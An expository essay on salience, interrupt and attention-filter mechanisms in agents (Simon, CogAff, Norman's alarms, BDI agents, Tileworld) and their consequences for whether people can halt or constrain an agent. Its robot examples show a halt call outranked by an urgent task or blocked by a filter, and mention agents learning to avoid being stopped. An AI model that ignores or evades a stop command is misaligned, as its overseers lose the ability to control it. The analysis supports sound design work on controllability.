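# Salience and interrupt mechanisms in agents and their consequences for controllability

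## Why an agent with several goals needs attention control and interrupts

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals, such as an animal, a person, a robot, or a computer program. Most agents have more goals than they can work on at once, and more happens around them than they can examine. So an agent needs a way to allocate its limited processing, and a way for urgent matters to interrupt its current work. An item's salience is how strongly it draws an agent's processing, whether or not the item is important. An interrupt is a signal that can suspend current activity and redirect processing to something else.

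Psychologists have used these mechanisms to explain human attention and emotion, and roboticists and AI researchers have built them into machines. They also matter when people give an agent orders. A rule such as "ask before deleting", or a shout of "stop", often reaches the agent as one more item among many, and then has an effect only if the agent processes it and puts it ahead of whatever else it is pursuing. This applies to hospital robots and to the software agents of 2026, which run on large language models and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

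### Simon's argument from deadlines

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon laid out the argument for interrupts in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He was answering the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained that computer programs lacked emotions and pursued one motive at a time, whereas almost everything people do serves several. Simon conceded that this was roughly true of existing programs. He wanted to show that the same kind of program could respond to many motives, and that much of what people call emotion would be a necessary part of it.

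The argument assumes a processor that does only a few things at once. Simon estimated that in a tenth of a second the human nervous system affects only a few chunks of memory, perhaps seven. A chunk is a familiar unit such as a digit or a short word. Part of his evidence was that people can attend to very little at a time. He also found it hard to see how a highly parallel system would behave coherently. If two components keep reading each other's results, each must account for how recent those results are, and whatever synchronises them will itself work serially.

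This premise is stronger than the argument needs. In *The basal ganglia*, a paper on a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) assume only that two or more systems seek the same restricted resource at the same time. This can happen even in a robot that computes on thousands of processors in parallel, because its systems still share one set of wheels.

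Simon next described a serial processor's work as a hierarchy in which a program calls subprograms, which call smaller ones, down to steps that the processor can execute immediately. For example, "walk to the 1400 block" breaks down into walking a block, crossing an intersection and checking the number, and walking a block breaks down further into moving the left foot, then the right. Everything the system does at any moment serves the program at the top, so such systems look single-minded.

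Each subprogram must also end and return control to the one above it. Simon listed four ways this can happen. A chess program may stop searching because it has achieved its goal of finding a checkmate. It may satisfice, Simon's word for stopping once it has found something good enough, such as a move that wins at least a pawn. It may run out of time and take the best move so far, which he called impatience. Or it may stop after trying a set of methods and failing with all of them, which he called discouragement. All four depend on the progress of the task itself, not on whether something else has become more pressing.

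An agent built this way can still serve several needs by queueing them, so that a new goal waits until the current program ends. Simon gave two conditions for this to work. Meeting all the needs must take, on average, a small fraction of the available time, and each goal must arise long enough before the agent has to achieve it to survive. Needs that recur regularly, such as sleep, can have fixed slots in a cycle.

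The environment also imposes deadlines on some goals, and an agent that works through its goals in a queue can miss them. The delay may be harmless in a mild environment but not when a predator is approaching. Simon concluded that an agent with real-time needs must have an interrupt system that meets two requirements. First, some process must run continuously, or almost continuously, to detect conditions that call for interrupting the current work. A single processor can do this by switching to the check very often. Second, this process must be able to set the current program aside when an urgent, high-priority need appears. The agent may later resume the old program or abandon it.

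Simon named three sources of interrupts: uncertain events in the environment, especially intense and unexpected ones; bodily needs; and associations in memory, as when a thought arouses anxiety. He argued that much of what people mean by emotion is the replacement of current goals by new ones, together with the bodily arousal that often follows. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) later grouped this idea with other "conflict" theories, in which emotions accompany interruptions and discrepancies among multiple goals.

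### Two needs and two thresholds

Simon sketched, without numbers, how bodily needs could interrupt an animal's current program. Each drive rises with the hours since the animal last satisfied it, and drives for needs with smaller stores in the body generally rise faster. When a drive reaches its threshold, it becomes urgent and interrupts the program.

To see what this achieves, suppose an animal is building a nest that takes 20 hours of work. Its thirst rises by 10 points an hour and its hunger by 4. Either one interrupts the building when it reaches 60 points and kills the animal at 100. Drinking takes half an hour and resets thirst to zero, and eating takes an hour and resets hunger to zero.

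| Hour | Thirst | Hunger | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | The animal starts on the nest |
| 6 | 60 | 24 | Thirst interrupts; the animal drinks |
| 12.5 | 60 | 50 | Thirst interrupts again |
| 15 | 20 | 60 | Hunger interrupts; the animal eats |
| 16 | 30 | 0 | Work on the nest resumes |

Thirst interrupts once more at hour 19, and the animal finishes the nest at hour 22.5. The interrupts have added two and a half hours to the 20 hours of building. Under a queue, the animal would have died of thirst at hour 10. If hunger had been its only other need, a queue would have worked, because hunger would have stood at 80 when the nest was done, with five hours left to find food. Whether an agent can do without interrupts therefore depends on its fastest need and its longest task.

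The threshold also has to fit the surroundings. At 60 points the animal has four hours to find water before it dies. If water is usually five hours away, the threshold must be 50 or lower, and the animal will interrupt its work more often.

Interrupts can also come too often. Simon observed that an intense and persistent stimulus may keep interrupting the response it triggered, so that no organised response forms. Prescott, Gonzalez and colleagues (2006), in *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, found a similar problem in a robot that chose its actions with a model of that brain circuit. The robot selected actions well under a wide range of conditions, but its behaviour partly disintegrated when it faced several highly salient alternatives at once.

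### What learning does to interrupts

In Simon's theory, learning changes which stimuli can interrupt an agent. Stimuli can gain this power through new associations, and they often lose it too. Learning also changes how the agent responds. A beginner tends to overcorrect, which causes another interruption, while a practised response usually resolves the problem. Learning can also go wrong. If the agent still fails to meet the need after an interruption, the painful result may make its next response hastier and worse.

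An agent has less need of interrupts to enforce a requirement, such as a rule, once the requirement is part of its program, because it then meets the requirement as it goes along. Simon's example is a novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation and keeps breaking off to attend to the road. The skilled cyclist seldom breaks off, because the program "carry on the conversation", with frequent interruptions, has been replaced by "carry on the conversation while keeping your balance". Simon called such additions side conditions.

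People are the most active and least predictable part of a person's environment, so many interrupts come from them. As children grow, they learn more cues from others that warrant interrupting what they are doing. They also learn to predict what others will do, which makes fewer interruptions necessary. Simon could not say which effect would be stronger, and cited only the common observation that emotion in social life seems to increase through adolescence and then decline.

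### Choosing a winner

A threshold determines when a need becomes urgent, but not which of two urgent needs should take priority. Prescott, Bryson and Seth call the general task action selection and describe it as resolving conflicts between competing behavioural alternatives. Arbitration is the procedure that resolves these conflicts by selecting which goal or action controls behaviour.

One widespread method gives each competing action a single number. In *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia* (2001), this number is called salience and encodes the propensity to select the action. Redgrave and colleagues explain that once activities as different as feeding, drinking and escape each have a salience on a common scale, a selector can compare them and give control to the strongest. A clean selector lets a competitor with even a slight lead win outright, and keeps the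 losers from disturbing the winner's action.

A well-known defect of winner-take-all selection is that it can switch back and forth between activities when the needs behind them are nearly equal. If an animal's thirst is at 62 and its hunger at 61, it drinks a little, thirst drops to 60, and hunger now leads. It then eats a little, and thirst leads again. Redgrave and colleagues call this dithering. The remedy is persistence, in which the selector gives extra support to the activity already in control, so that a competing activity must beat it by a margin.

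Some selectors use a fixed order of priority instead of comparing strengths each time. In the subsumption architecture, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks developed for mobile robots, the designer stacks behaviours in layers, and higher layers can suppress the output of lower ones but not vice versa. This lets a robot with few goals respond quickly. Redgrave and colleagues note that the right order becomes hard to work out as the number of behaviours grows.

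Neither kind of design has a single master goal. In *A proposal for a study of motive processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) took as a starting point, citing Simon, that people have several independent sources of motivation and no top-level goal from which all the others derive. Their line of work led to CogAff, an architecture in which motives compete to pass an attention filter.

### A delivery robot, and two kinds of control

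A robot that delivers parcels in a hospital might be running late with one. The shortest route is through a corridor that staff have told it to avoid, and on the way someone calls out to it to halt. The corridor ban and the call are both external rules, meaning instructions or limits that people set for the agent.

Simon's article is about self-control, an agent's ability to direct its own attention. Controllability is how far people outside the agent can redirect, limit or stop it while it runs. No one gives orders to the organism Simon describes, so any conclusion about controllability is an inference from his mechanism.

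Suppose that the robot treats the call to halt as one more competitor, with a salience of 80. When the parcel is on time, delivery has a salience of 50, plus 15 for persistence because it is the current activity. The robot stops because 80 exceeds 65. When the parcel is late, delivery's salience rises to 70, and the same 15 for persistence brings it to 85, so the robot drives on. The person made the same call both times, but the robot's motive to deliver was stronger the second time. Simon predicted a similar effect in animals, that sensitivity to interruption should fall as the drive behind the current activity intensifies.

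The robot in the second episode may have shown faultless self-control, since it kept to its most urgent task and did not dither. But the features that protect its work from distraction also protect it from the person in the corridor. Controllability requires very little self-control, because a robot that dithers between two parcels is still easy to stop if it has a switch that cuts power to the wheels.

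*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), an international technical specification, defines controllability as the property that allows a controller, either a person or another external agent, to intervene in a system's functioning. On this definition an AI system "does not control itself", however well it manages its own attention. To be controllable, the system must be able to represent its states to the controller and to accept and execute the controller's instructions. A system that can no longer listen for or carry out feasible instructions is in an "out of control state". The listed causes include broken communication and limited resources.

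The condition about instructions closely matches Simon's requirements, because an agent has to notice an instruction and then set its current program aside. An agent so busy that it stops checking for instructions meets neither the condition nor Simon's requirements. The condition about showing its state has no counterpart in Simon. An organism can regulate itself without revealing what it is about to do, but an overseer who cannot see that the robot is heading for the forbidden corridor has no reason to call out.

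Machine designers normally don't make the command to halt compete with other demands on the machine's attention. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) requires an emergency stop that a person can trigger with a single action, that is available at all times, and that overrides the machine's other functions. ISO (1996) already required this in every operating mode. Because such a stop isn't ranked by salience, a late task can't outrank it.

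### Hard and soft constraints

The corridor ban poses a different design problem, because it applies during the whole journey. It can be treated as one of Simon's side conditions, so that "deliver the parcel" becomes "deliver the parcel while keeping out of that corridor". Simon pointed out that most goals already have this form. A hungry gentleman, for example, wants a dinner that he has obtained legally and can eat with knife and fork, and nothing marks out one of these criteria as the real goal. The robot can carry the ban in its plan, but the call to halt is harder to build in this way because nobody knows beforehand when it will come, so the robot needs an interrupt to receive it.

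A side condition can be a hard or a soft constraint. A hard constraint removes options before the agent compares them, so no motive can outweigh it, however strong. A soft constraint is one consideration in the comparison, and other considerations can outweigh it. The chess programs that Simon discussed had both kinds. They considered only legal moves, and among those they weighed factors such as the safety of their pieces and control of the centre.

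With the corridor as a soft constraint, the robot's behaviour depends on how late it is. Suppose the corridor saves 8 minutes and entering it carries a penalty of 40 points. The robot values each minute saved at 2 points when it is on time, plus 1 point for every ten minutes it is late. On time, the short cut is worth 16 points, so the robot goes the long way round. At 30 minutes late, the short cut is worth 40 points, equal to the penalty. At 40 minutes late, it is worth 48, and the robot enters the corridor even though nobody has changed the rule. A penalty of 400 would keep the robot out until it was eight hours late. If the designers also capped the value of a saved minute at 10 points, the short cut could never be worth more than 80, and the soft constraint would work as well as a ban, as long as the corridor offered nothing else of value.

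Robot software offers both kinds. Nav2, a navigation package for mobile robots, reads a map on which people have marked areas to avoid. According to Nav2's *Navigating with Keepout Zones*, the robot never enters cells marked as fully occupied. It can enter cells with values from 1 to 99, but the higher the value, the sooner the planner tries to steer it out.

Even a hard constraint works only where the software applies it. Nav2 uses one map for planning routes and another for driving. If a keep-out zone is marked only on the planning map, the planner routes around it, but a robot that cuts a corner can still drive through it. If the zone is marked only on the driving map, the robot will not enter it, but the planned route may still lead into it. Nav2 recommends marking the zone on both maps in most cases. Some planners also check only the robot's centre point at first, so its edges may enter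 the zone unless a further setting is used.

A ban can also trap an agent. If the robot ends up inside the forbidden corridor, every cell around it is off limits, including those on the way out. Nav2's *Keepout Filter Parameters* documents an option, off by default, that replaces the absolute ban with a very high penalty while the robot is inside, so that it can leave and still has a reason to.

The same distinction appears in the guidance that companies write for language models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly gives its model, Claude, priorities to weigh, but separately lists a few things Claude should never do, which it calls hard constraints. A chess program enforces the rules by generating only legal moves, but a written rule doesn't remove any options by itself, so whether it is hard in practice depends on how training or surrounding software implements it.

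### Four questions

Four questions bring out what any such mechanism means for control from outside.

1. What can interrupt? The robot may listen for calls all the time, only between deliveries, or not at all. If it never registers the call, nothing further down the line can help.

2. How is the winner chosen? A call that competes on salience can lose to a late parcel. A call that overrides everything cannot.

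3. Does an external rule act as a hard or a soft constraint? The wording seldom settles this. "Keep out of the corridor" may stand for a blocked cell on a map or for a penalty of 40 points.

4. What do learning and time do to it? Lateness grows by the minute, and a stimulus that once interrupted may cease to. If people often call out to the robot for no good reason, a robot that learns as Simon's organisms do may come to ignore them. A machine that learns from reward may even learn to avoid being stopped, and researchers have designed reinforcement learners that do not.

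## CogAff: motives that compete to pass an attention filter

The hospital robot kept driving because it ranked a late parcel above the call to halt. An agent can also miss such a call if a filter blocks it before the agent compares it with anything. These filters are central to CogAff, a family of designs for minds that the philosopher Aaron Sloman and his colleagues developed at the University of Birmingham. In their Cognition and Affect project, which began in 1991, they asked what any agent, animal or machine, needs if it has several motives of its own and too little processing capacity to consider them all.

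### Three layers and an alarm system

CogAff is a general scheme for describing architectures, and H-CogAff is its model of a human-like mind. *Mental Perturbance* (Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska, 2020) describes three layers that run at the same time.

The reactive layer perceives, acts and creates motives. Many of its processes run in parallel, and none of them weighs alternatives. The deliberative layer evaluates motives, plans, schedules and makes decisions, but it can handle only a few things at once. The third layer, meta-management, monitors and steers deliberation. It can, for example, postpone considering a new goal until a convenient moment.

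Motive generators each monitor a condition and create a motive when it holds. They can do this during deliberation, so a person can start to want food halfway through a calculation.

The reactive layer also contains alarms, which are fast pattern detectors that can redirect the whole system at once. For example, an animal freezes at a shadow overhead before it has worked out what cast it. Alarms act too quickly for their detections to be checked first, so some will be false.

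### Motives that serve no reward

Beaudoin and Sloman distinguish goals that matter as a means to something else from goals that matter to the agent in themselves. The second kind needs no further justification inside the agent. A generator detects its condition and produces the goal without any calculation of what the agent will gain.

Sloman later called this architecture-based motivation and contrasted it with the common assumption that every motive aims at a reward. In his evolutionary argument, a young animal may want to investigate any new object simply because a generator fires when it sees one. Natural selection can favour that generator because ancestors that explored learned useful things, but the animal need not know of the benefit or expect it. If satisfying the motive counts as the reward, then "reward" only means that the agent got what it wanted and no longer explains why the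 agent wanted it.

If Sloman is right, changing such an agent's rewards may not change what it pursues. People who want to do that would have to change its motive generators. This is an inference from his argument, which is about where motives come from, not who controls them.

### Insistence, importance, urgency and intensity

The attention filter stands between the generators and deliberation. A motive surfaces, meaning that the agent deliberates about it, only if its insistence exceeds the filter's current threshold. Insistence is a quick estimate of how important and urgent a motive is, and it determines how readily the motive diverts attention, so it is a form of salience. The threshold varies. Beaudoin and colleagues give the example of a hungry agent that comes across a rare source of energy while under attack. The attack has raised the threshold above the insistence of the motive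 to approach the food, so the agent may not notice that it has the motive.

Insistence is an estimate of a goal's importance and urgency. Importance is how much the goal matters, either in itself or as a means. A goal can be a means to something very important and still not matter much if the agent has other ways of getting there. Beaudoin and Sloman distinguish two forms of urgency. Terminal urgency is the time left before it is too late to achieve the goal. At a quarter to five, for example, an agent has fifteen minutes left to catch the five o'clock train. Gradual urgency is how much the agent loses by delaying, as when a student loses five points for each day that a paper is late. Urgency does not always rise steadily; for example, the right time to plant seeds recurs every year.

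In the robot nursery described below, a sender uses a simple rule to assign a signal a number, called its intensity. The receiver bases the signal's insistence on this number.

An agent has to compute each motive's insistence by crude rules. Working out the motive's true importance and urgency first could avoid mistakes, but that takes deliberation, which the filter exists to protect from unnecessary work. Because the rules are crude, the filter can block a motive that deserved attention or admit one that the agent has already considered and rejected.

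Once a motive has surfaced, deliberation can use better information, which need not be numerical. Beaudoin and Sloman describe a committee member who will not tolerate discrimination on irrelevant grounds. When he recognises that a proposal discriminates, he opposes it or tries to change it. They concede that one could represent his norm as an infinite weight, but nothing requires it. Such a norm can work as a hard constraint, but only for matters that reach deliberation.

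### One motive in the robot nursery

To test these ideas, Beaudoin and Sloman proposed a simulated nursery. Robot babies wander through areas bounded by ditches. They can fall in, run out of battery, fall ill, or turn violent when too many share an area. Simple robot nannies watch them and report problems to a nursemaid, a stationary machine outside the nursery, which plans what to do and sends the nannies instructions. The nursemaid can't process every report, so it needs a filter.

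One baby's low battery shows how a motive travels through the system.

1. A nanny notices that the baby's charge has fallen below a set level. Its rule is that the lower the charge, the higher the intensity, and it sends a signal with intensity 4.

2. The signal reaches the filter. The scenario gives no figure for the threshold, but the signal gets through. Had the nursemaid been busy with something more urgent and important, the threshold would have been higher and might have kept the signal out.

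3. The nursemaid is already dealing with an overcrowded area. That signal had an intensity of only 3, but it came earlier. The nursemaid tells a nanny to move a baby elsewhere and turns to the battery.

4. While it is thinking about the battery, its monitoring processes infer that another baby is missing. This baby is old, and the nursemaid gives priority to older babies, so the signal has an intensity of 5. It interrupts the work on the battery.

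5. The nursemaid asks every nanny to report what it can see, and sets itself a reminder to send out a search if the baby doesn't turn up. Then it resumes the suspended problem.

6. It orders a nanny to carry the first baby to the recharge point. Since this would overcrowd the area around the recharge point, it has another nanny take a baby out.

All this time a third baby's battery is also running low, and the nursemaid pays no attention to it.

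The nursemaid handled the overcrowding signal first, even though it was the weakest of the three. A motive's insistence determines whether the nursemaid deliberates about it at all. The nursemaid then chooses what to work on based on fuller assessments of importance, urgency, opportunity and cost, and on what it has already begun.

Beaudoin was still programming the nursemaid when he and Sloman described it in 1991. He set out a fuller design in his 1994 doctoral thesis. *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy* (Norman, 1997) describes that design as broad but shallow, and reports that researchers had since implemented parts of it in the nursery using SIM_AGENT, a toolkit for building simulated agents.

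### Disturbance as a by-product

Sloman and Croucher (1981) had already argued, in *Why robots will have emotions*, that emotions arise in designs of this type when motives interact with one another and with beliefs and perceptions. The real or imagined violation of one motive can disturb processes that another motive started.

The argument builds on Simon's case for interrupts. The mechanisms that create motives and let some of them interrupt must be quick, so they will sometimes let a motive disturb work the agent should have continued. Sloman later wrote that the mechanisms such a machine needs are "INCIDENTALLY" capable of producing emotional states, so nobody has to add emotion separately. He also wrote that feeling those states would take additional machinery for self-monitoring.

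The argument depends mainly on the claim that no filter can be perfect while using little computation. This is plausible for an agent in a world as varied as ours. In a small, predictable setting, a designer might be able to list every case that warrants an interruption, and then the by-product need not appear.

The group came to call the resulting state perturbance. *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes* (Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin, 1996) defines it as a partial or total loss of control of attention and uses it to interpret human grief. A bereaved person's generators keep producing motives about the person who died, such as wanting to tell her some news. These motives have high insistence, so they keep surfacing even though deliberation has established that nothing can satisfy them and meta-management tries to turn attention elsewhere. The nursemaid's case is simpler. If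 a baby dies while the nursemaid is planning to save it, the nursemaid should find the plans that served that goal and delete them.

Perturbance is a disposition, so it can persist even when it isn't disrupting attention. Beaudoin and Sloman observe that someone in love may not think about the beloved during a very demanding task, because the thoughts can't get through the filter. The thoughts return when the filter's threshold drops.

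The grief analysis shows that the design can make sense of a familiar experience, but it is not evidence that people are built this way. Wright and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim the architecture is part of the causal structure of the human mind.

### Should emotion be a component?

The psychologist Nancy Alvarado and her IBM colleagues Sam Adams and Steve Burbeck rejected the view that emotion is a by-product. Their 2002 paper, *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, called Sloman's architecture valuable but "perhaps ultimately unworkable" unless emotion has a more active part in it. They proposed a dedicated mechanism to coordinate the layers, allow flexible responses to new situations, help the system acquire meanings from experience, and let it learn new goals and act on them.

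The mechanism has two main variables. Valence marks an event as good or bad for the agent's goals. Arousal sets how strongly the event affects the rest of the system, and high arousal narrows attention. Because one general signal reaches all the processes, the designer needn't foresee each conflict between them and write a response to it.

Much of their evidence comes from studies of people. Brain injuries that impair emotion also impair judgement, and changing people's moods in experiments changes their memory, perception and attention. Good moods help people solve problems, which is hard to explain if emotion consists only of alarms and conflicts over resources.

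Alvarado and colleagues quote Sloman as saying that mechanisms required for intelligence sometimes produce emotions, but that this doesn't mean intelligence requires emotions. The human evidence doesn't refute him, because it shows only that emotion and thought are entangled in one kind of mind, and other capable minds might be built differently. Beaudoin and Sloman had also raised a difficulty for Oatley and Johnson-Laird's earlier theory, which included a special emotional system. They pointed out that people often change plans in everyday life, but few of these changes are emotional, and people can revise even very important plans without emotion.

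Part of the dispute is about terminology. Alvarado and colleagues count faint, unnoticed shifts of good and bad feeling as emotion, whereas Sloman's by-product argument is mainly about disturbances. They also interpret him as claiming that a by-product has no direct causal role in thought or behaviour. That reading doesn't fit perturbance, which by definition affects what the agent attends to.

The two designs differ in where engineers can correct a fault. With a single arousal variable, engineers can measure it and turn it down. If disturbances come from the interaction of generators, filter and plans, they would have to adjust all of these. But a single variable that affects every process can also do damage in all of them. For example, a robot whose attention narrows under high arousal may stop noticing people when they most need to get its attention. Neither side discusses this.

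### Norman's alarms

The nursery papers did not specify how an agent should set its threshold. Timothy Norman, then a doctoral student at University College London, worked out a procedure for setting it and programmed a prototype. Each of his "alarms" is a wrapper that hides a goal from the planner until the goal's intensity exceeds a threshold, like an alarm clock set for a task. These alarms have little in common with the alarms in H-CogAff.

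In the basic case, intensity rises linearly from when the goal becomes relevant until the latest safe time to start on it, when it equals the goal's importance. In Norman's simulated warehouse, one goal, with an importance of 10, was to prepare an order. It became relevant at 10pm on Sunday and had to be finished by 10am on Monday. The work would take an hour, so the latest safe start was 9am, eleven hours after the goal became relevant. At 6am, eight of those hours had passed, and the intensity was 10 × 8/11, or about 7.3. The threshold was 5, so the agent considered the goal. It decided to wait, which reset the intensity to zero. The intensity then rose three times as fast, and at 8am the agent took up the goal.

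The threshold rises when goals come up for consideration faster than the agent can handle, and falls when they come up too slowly. The rate the agent can handle depends on how much time it has already committed, with imminent commitments counting most.

Norman also put a ceiling on the threshold, equal to a weighted average of the importance of the actions the agent is planning. In his example, a hero named Dudley has a sweetheart, Nell, who is tied to a railway track. While Dudley is rescuing her, the ceiling is high and he doesn't think of lunch. When he is eating lunch, the ceiling is low no matter how busy he is with it, so news of Nell gets through. The ceiling therefore prevents an agent from becoming unreachable because it is busy with unimportant work, though the agent can still become very hard to reach when its work rates as important.

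Norman simulated 24 hours in the warehouse. The agent began with 28 goals waiting and one under way. At 6am seven of the 28 exceeded the threshold, and the agent took up four. The threshold reached 7.5 by 11am and fell to between 2 and 3 in the small hours, when the agent attended to chores long before they were due. The goal of tidying one storeroom reached its maximum intensity of 5 at 2pm, but the agent didn't consider it until 8pm, when the threshold had fallen back to 5.

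These figures show that the mechanism limits attention as intended. They come from one simulated day, in which Norman adjusted the threshold by hand at least once, and they don't measure how much the alarms improved the agent's performance. Norman also acknowledged that while a high threshold keeps a goal out of consideration, the agent may do something that makes the goal impossible to achieve. This hardly matters for an untidy storeroom, but if the suppressed item were a rule against an irreversible action, such as deleting files, the agent might consider the rule only after breaking it.

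An outsider does have one way to stop a task in the warehouse, since a customer can cancel an order. The agent stores each goal with its reasons for adopting it, such as "the customer requires this order", and drops the goal when a reason no longer holds. A cancellation therefore removes the goal instead of competing with it. If a goal is still waiting, the agent checks the reasons only when the alarm goes off, which is early enough because it has not yet begun the work.

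### The call to halt, traced twice

Sloman's group was studying how an agent controls its own attention. Nobody in the nursery gives the nursemaid orders. An administrator outside announces how many babies are about to arrive, but even this message arrives as another signal with an intensity. We therefore have to infer what the architecture implies for a person who wants to stop an agent.

Suppose the delivery robot has H-CogAff's three layers and treats the call to halt as a motive. A generator in the reactive layer recognises the word and assigns the motive an insistence of 80 because the voice is loud and close. On a quiet corridor the threshold is 60, so the motive surfaces, and the robot considers who is calling and why, then stops. Later the robot is steering a late parcel through a crowd and the threshold has risen to 85, so the same call doesn't surface. It never reaches the layer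 that would weigh it against the parcel, so a hard constraint in that layer, such as "always stop when staff say so", would make no difference. The caller might get through by shouting louder, but control of the robot would then depend on how loudly the caller can shout.

Even a call that passes the attention filter may not stop the robot in time, because deliberation takes a while and meta-management may postpone the new goal until the robot is clear of the crowd.

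Now suppose the designers make the call trigger an alarm. The reactive layer matches the sound and stops the wheels directly, regardless of the filter's threshold or how late the parcel is. The stop is registered in the deliberative layer only afterwards. Because the alarm must be quick, it will make mistakes. It may stop the robot when a nurse shouts "halt" to a child, and miss a patient who murmurs "please wait". The robot also still has its motive to deliver the parcel, so unless the wheels stay locked until a person releases them, it can plan a new route and set off again.

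Designers also need to check whether signals that take the bypass can still be blocked. The nursemaid's specification lets very intense signals, such as a report of a baby at the edge of a ditch, bypass normal processing and interrupt planning. But these signals must also exceed a threshold, which rises with the urgency and importance of the current plan. A halt call sent by that route could therefore still fail if the agent is busy with an urgent or important plan.

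Beaudoin and colleagues count an alarm's effect on the deliberative layer as perturbance when meta-management can't easily suppress it. A halt call needs this effect if people are to stop the robot reliably. An agent that became better at mastering its disturbances would have more self-control, but it might also become better at overriding the halt call.

Alarms can undermine external rules as well as enforce them. If the ban on the forbidden corridor exists only in the deliberative layer, it only keeps the corridor out of the robot's planned routes. A collision alarm that makes the robot swerve away from a trolley bypasses the plan, so the swerve may take the robot through the corridor door. The reactive layer needs the ban too, just as a Nav2 keep-out zone usually belongs on both the planning map and the driving map.

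## Belief-desire-intention agents: when to reconsider a plan

CogAff's filter keeps out motives that are too weak. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents have a filter that keeps out even attractive options if they conflict with the agent's existing plans. These designs grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of why people with limited time should mostly stick to their plans.

### Why an intention should resist reconsideration

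In this tradition, a belief is something the agent takes to be true, a desire is an outcome it would like to bring about, and an intention is a course of action it has committed to. Someone can want both to stay late at a party and to be asleep by ten, but can't sensibly intend both.

A real agent cannot work out the best action afresh at every moment, as an ideal reasoner could, because deliberation takes time. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) points out that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its reasoning. Intentions save most of this work. A woman who has decided to attend a meeting has a definite problem to solve, which is how to get there on time. She can ignore options that would make her miss it and plan the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there. She loses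 these benefits if she keeps reconsidering whether to go.

Bratman therefore holds that an intention should be stable, meaning that it resists reconsideration, but still revocable, because the agent formed it on incomplete information. For the same reason, plans should leave details open. A plan to spend all one's cash on lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan to buy the book that leaves the payment method open, since the agent could pay by credit card.

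People usually follow habits rather than decide whether to reconsider an intention. On Bratman's account, it is rational not to reconsider if this comes from a habit that is reasonable to have, judged by its consequences. Bratman later conjectured that designers of AI planners could apply this standard without the restrictions he thought a theory of human rationality needed.

The computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff put these ideas into formal logic and distinguished three degrees of commitment, which Leask reviews in *GROVE*, a doctoral thesis on revising intentions. Suppose a Mars rover intends to collect a rock that turns out to be the tip of a buried boulder. A blindly committed rover keeps trying, because it drops an intention only when it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded rover also drops an intention when success is impossible, so it gives up on the rock. An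 open-minded rover does the same, but it also drops an intention when it no longer has the goal that the intention served. If mission control could delete the goal of collecting rocks, only the open-minded rover would stop because of that.

### The filter and the override

The architecture of Bratman and his colleagues, later known as IRMA, handles a new option in three steps.

1. One component proposes ways to fill the gaps in existing plans. Another, the opportunity analyser, proposes options when the surroundings change, including ways to avoid a threat.

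2. A compatibility filter compares each option with the agent's current plans. Compatible options go on to deliberation, which weighs them and adds the winner to the plans.

3. A filter override runs alongside the filter. It contains conditions under which an incompatible option deserves consideration anyway. If the option meets one of them, the agent weighs it against the intention it conflicts with, and may still decide to keep that intention.

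Like CogAff's filter, this one must use little computation, so it makes mistakes. It might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. Bratman and colleagues accept that it may be "leaky", letting through options that conflict with the plan, or "clogged", blocking options that are compatible with it.

This gives four combinations. The agent deliberates about a compatible option whether or not the option triggers the override. It also deliberates about an incompatible option that triggers the override, and is then being cautious. If an incompatible option doesn't trigger the override, the agent never deliberates about it and is being bold.

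Caution and boldness can each be a mistake. Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, an imaginary repair robot that plans to fix a computer display by replacing its picture tube and brings a new one.

| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | What deliberation leads to, or would have led to | Mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Yes | A much cheaper repair | No |
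| The old tube is repairable | Yes | A slightly better repair, not worth the time spent deciding | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Yes | The original plan | Yes |
| An inferior spare tube is lying there | No | The original plan | No |
| A slightly better spare is there, and deciding is easy | No | A worthwhile improvement | Yes |
| A slightly better spare is there, but deciding would hold up important work | No | An improvement not worth the time | No |

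No override can avoid all these mistakes. If one fired exactly when deliberation would produce a worthwhile change, the agent could skip deliberation and adopt the option. An override tuned to waste less deliberation will miss more opportunities, and vice versa. The right balance depends on the stakes. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should reconsider replacing one whenever an alternative turns up, but if the choice is between two tubes that hardly differ, it should use the one it brought.

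### Tileworld

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world called Tileworld in 1990 to study this balance. An agent moves around a grid with obstacles and pushes tiles into holes. Each hole is worth some number of points, and holes appear and disappear while the agent works.

*Intention reconsideration in artificial agents* (Cariani 2024) describes how the agent chose between holes. Its override fired when a new hole was worth more than the current one by over a set number of points. Lowering that number made the agent more cautious. In the more careful of two versions, the agent then deliberated by dividing a hole's points by the work involved, measured as the distance to the hole plus twice the distance from the hole to each tile needed.

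Suppose the agent is heading for a 6-point hole 2 squares away, and the single tile it needs lies 1 square from the hole. The hole's value is 6 / (2 + 2), or 1.5. A 12-point hole then opens 4 squares from the agent and needs two tiles, which lie 1 and 3 squares from that hole. If the override's margin is 5 points, it fires, because the new hole's score is 6 points higher. But the new hole's value is 12 / (4 + 2 + 6), or 1, so the agent keeps its plan and has wasted the deliberation.

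The original Tileworld was poorly suited to measuring the benefits of deliberation because agents had very little to deliberate about. Pollack explains in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* that filling holes was the only kind of top-level goal, and that a hole earned the same score however the agent filled it.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simpler Tileworld in 1991 and replaced the override with a timer. Their cautious agents reconsidered at every tick, their bold agents only after completing the current plan, and others after a fixed number of ticks. Kinny and Georgeff also varied how fast the world changed and how much time planning took. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on needless reconsideration, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. Leask also reports that agents that immediately dropped impossible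 intentions usually beat blindly committed ones, and that the most effective strategy was to reconsider in response to particular kinds of change.

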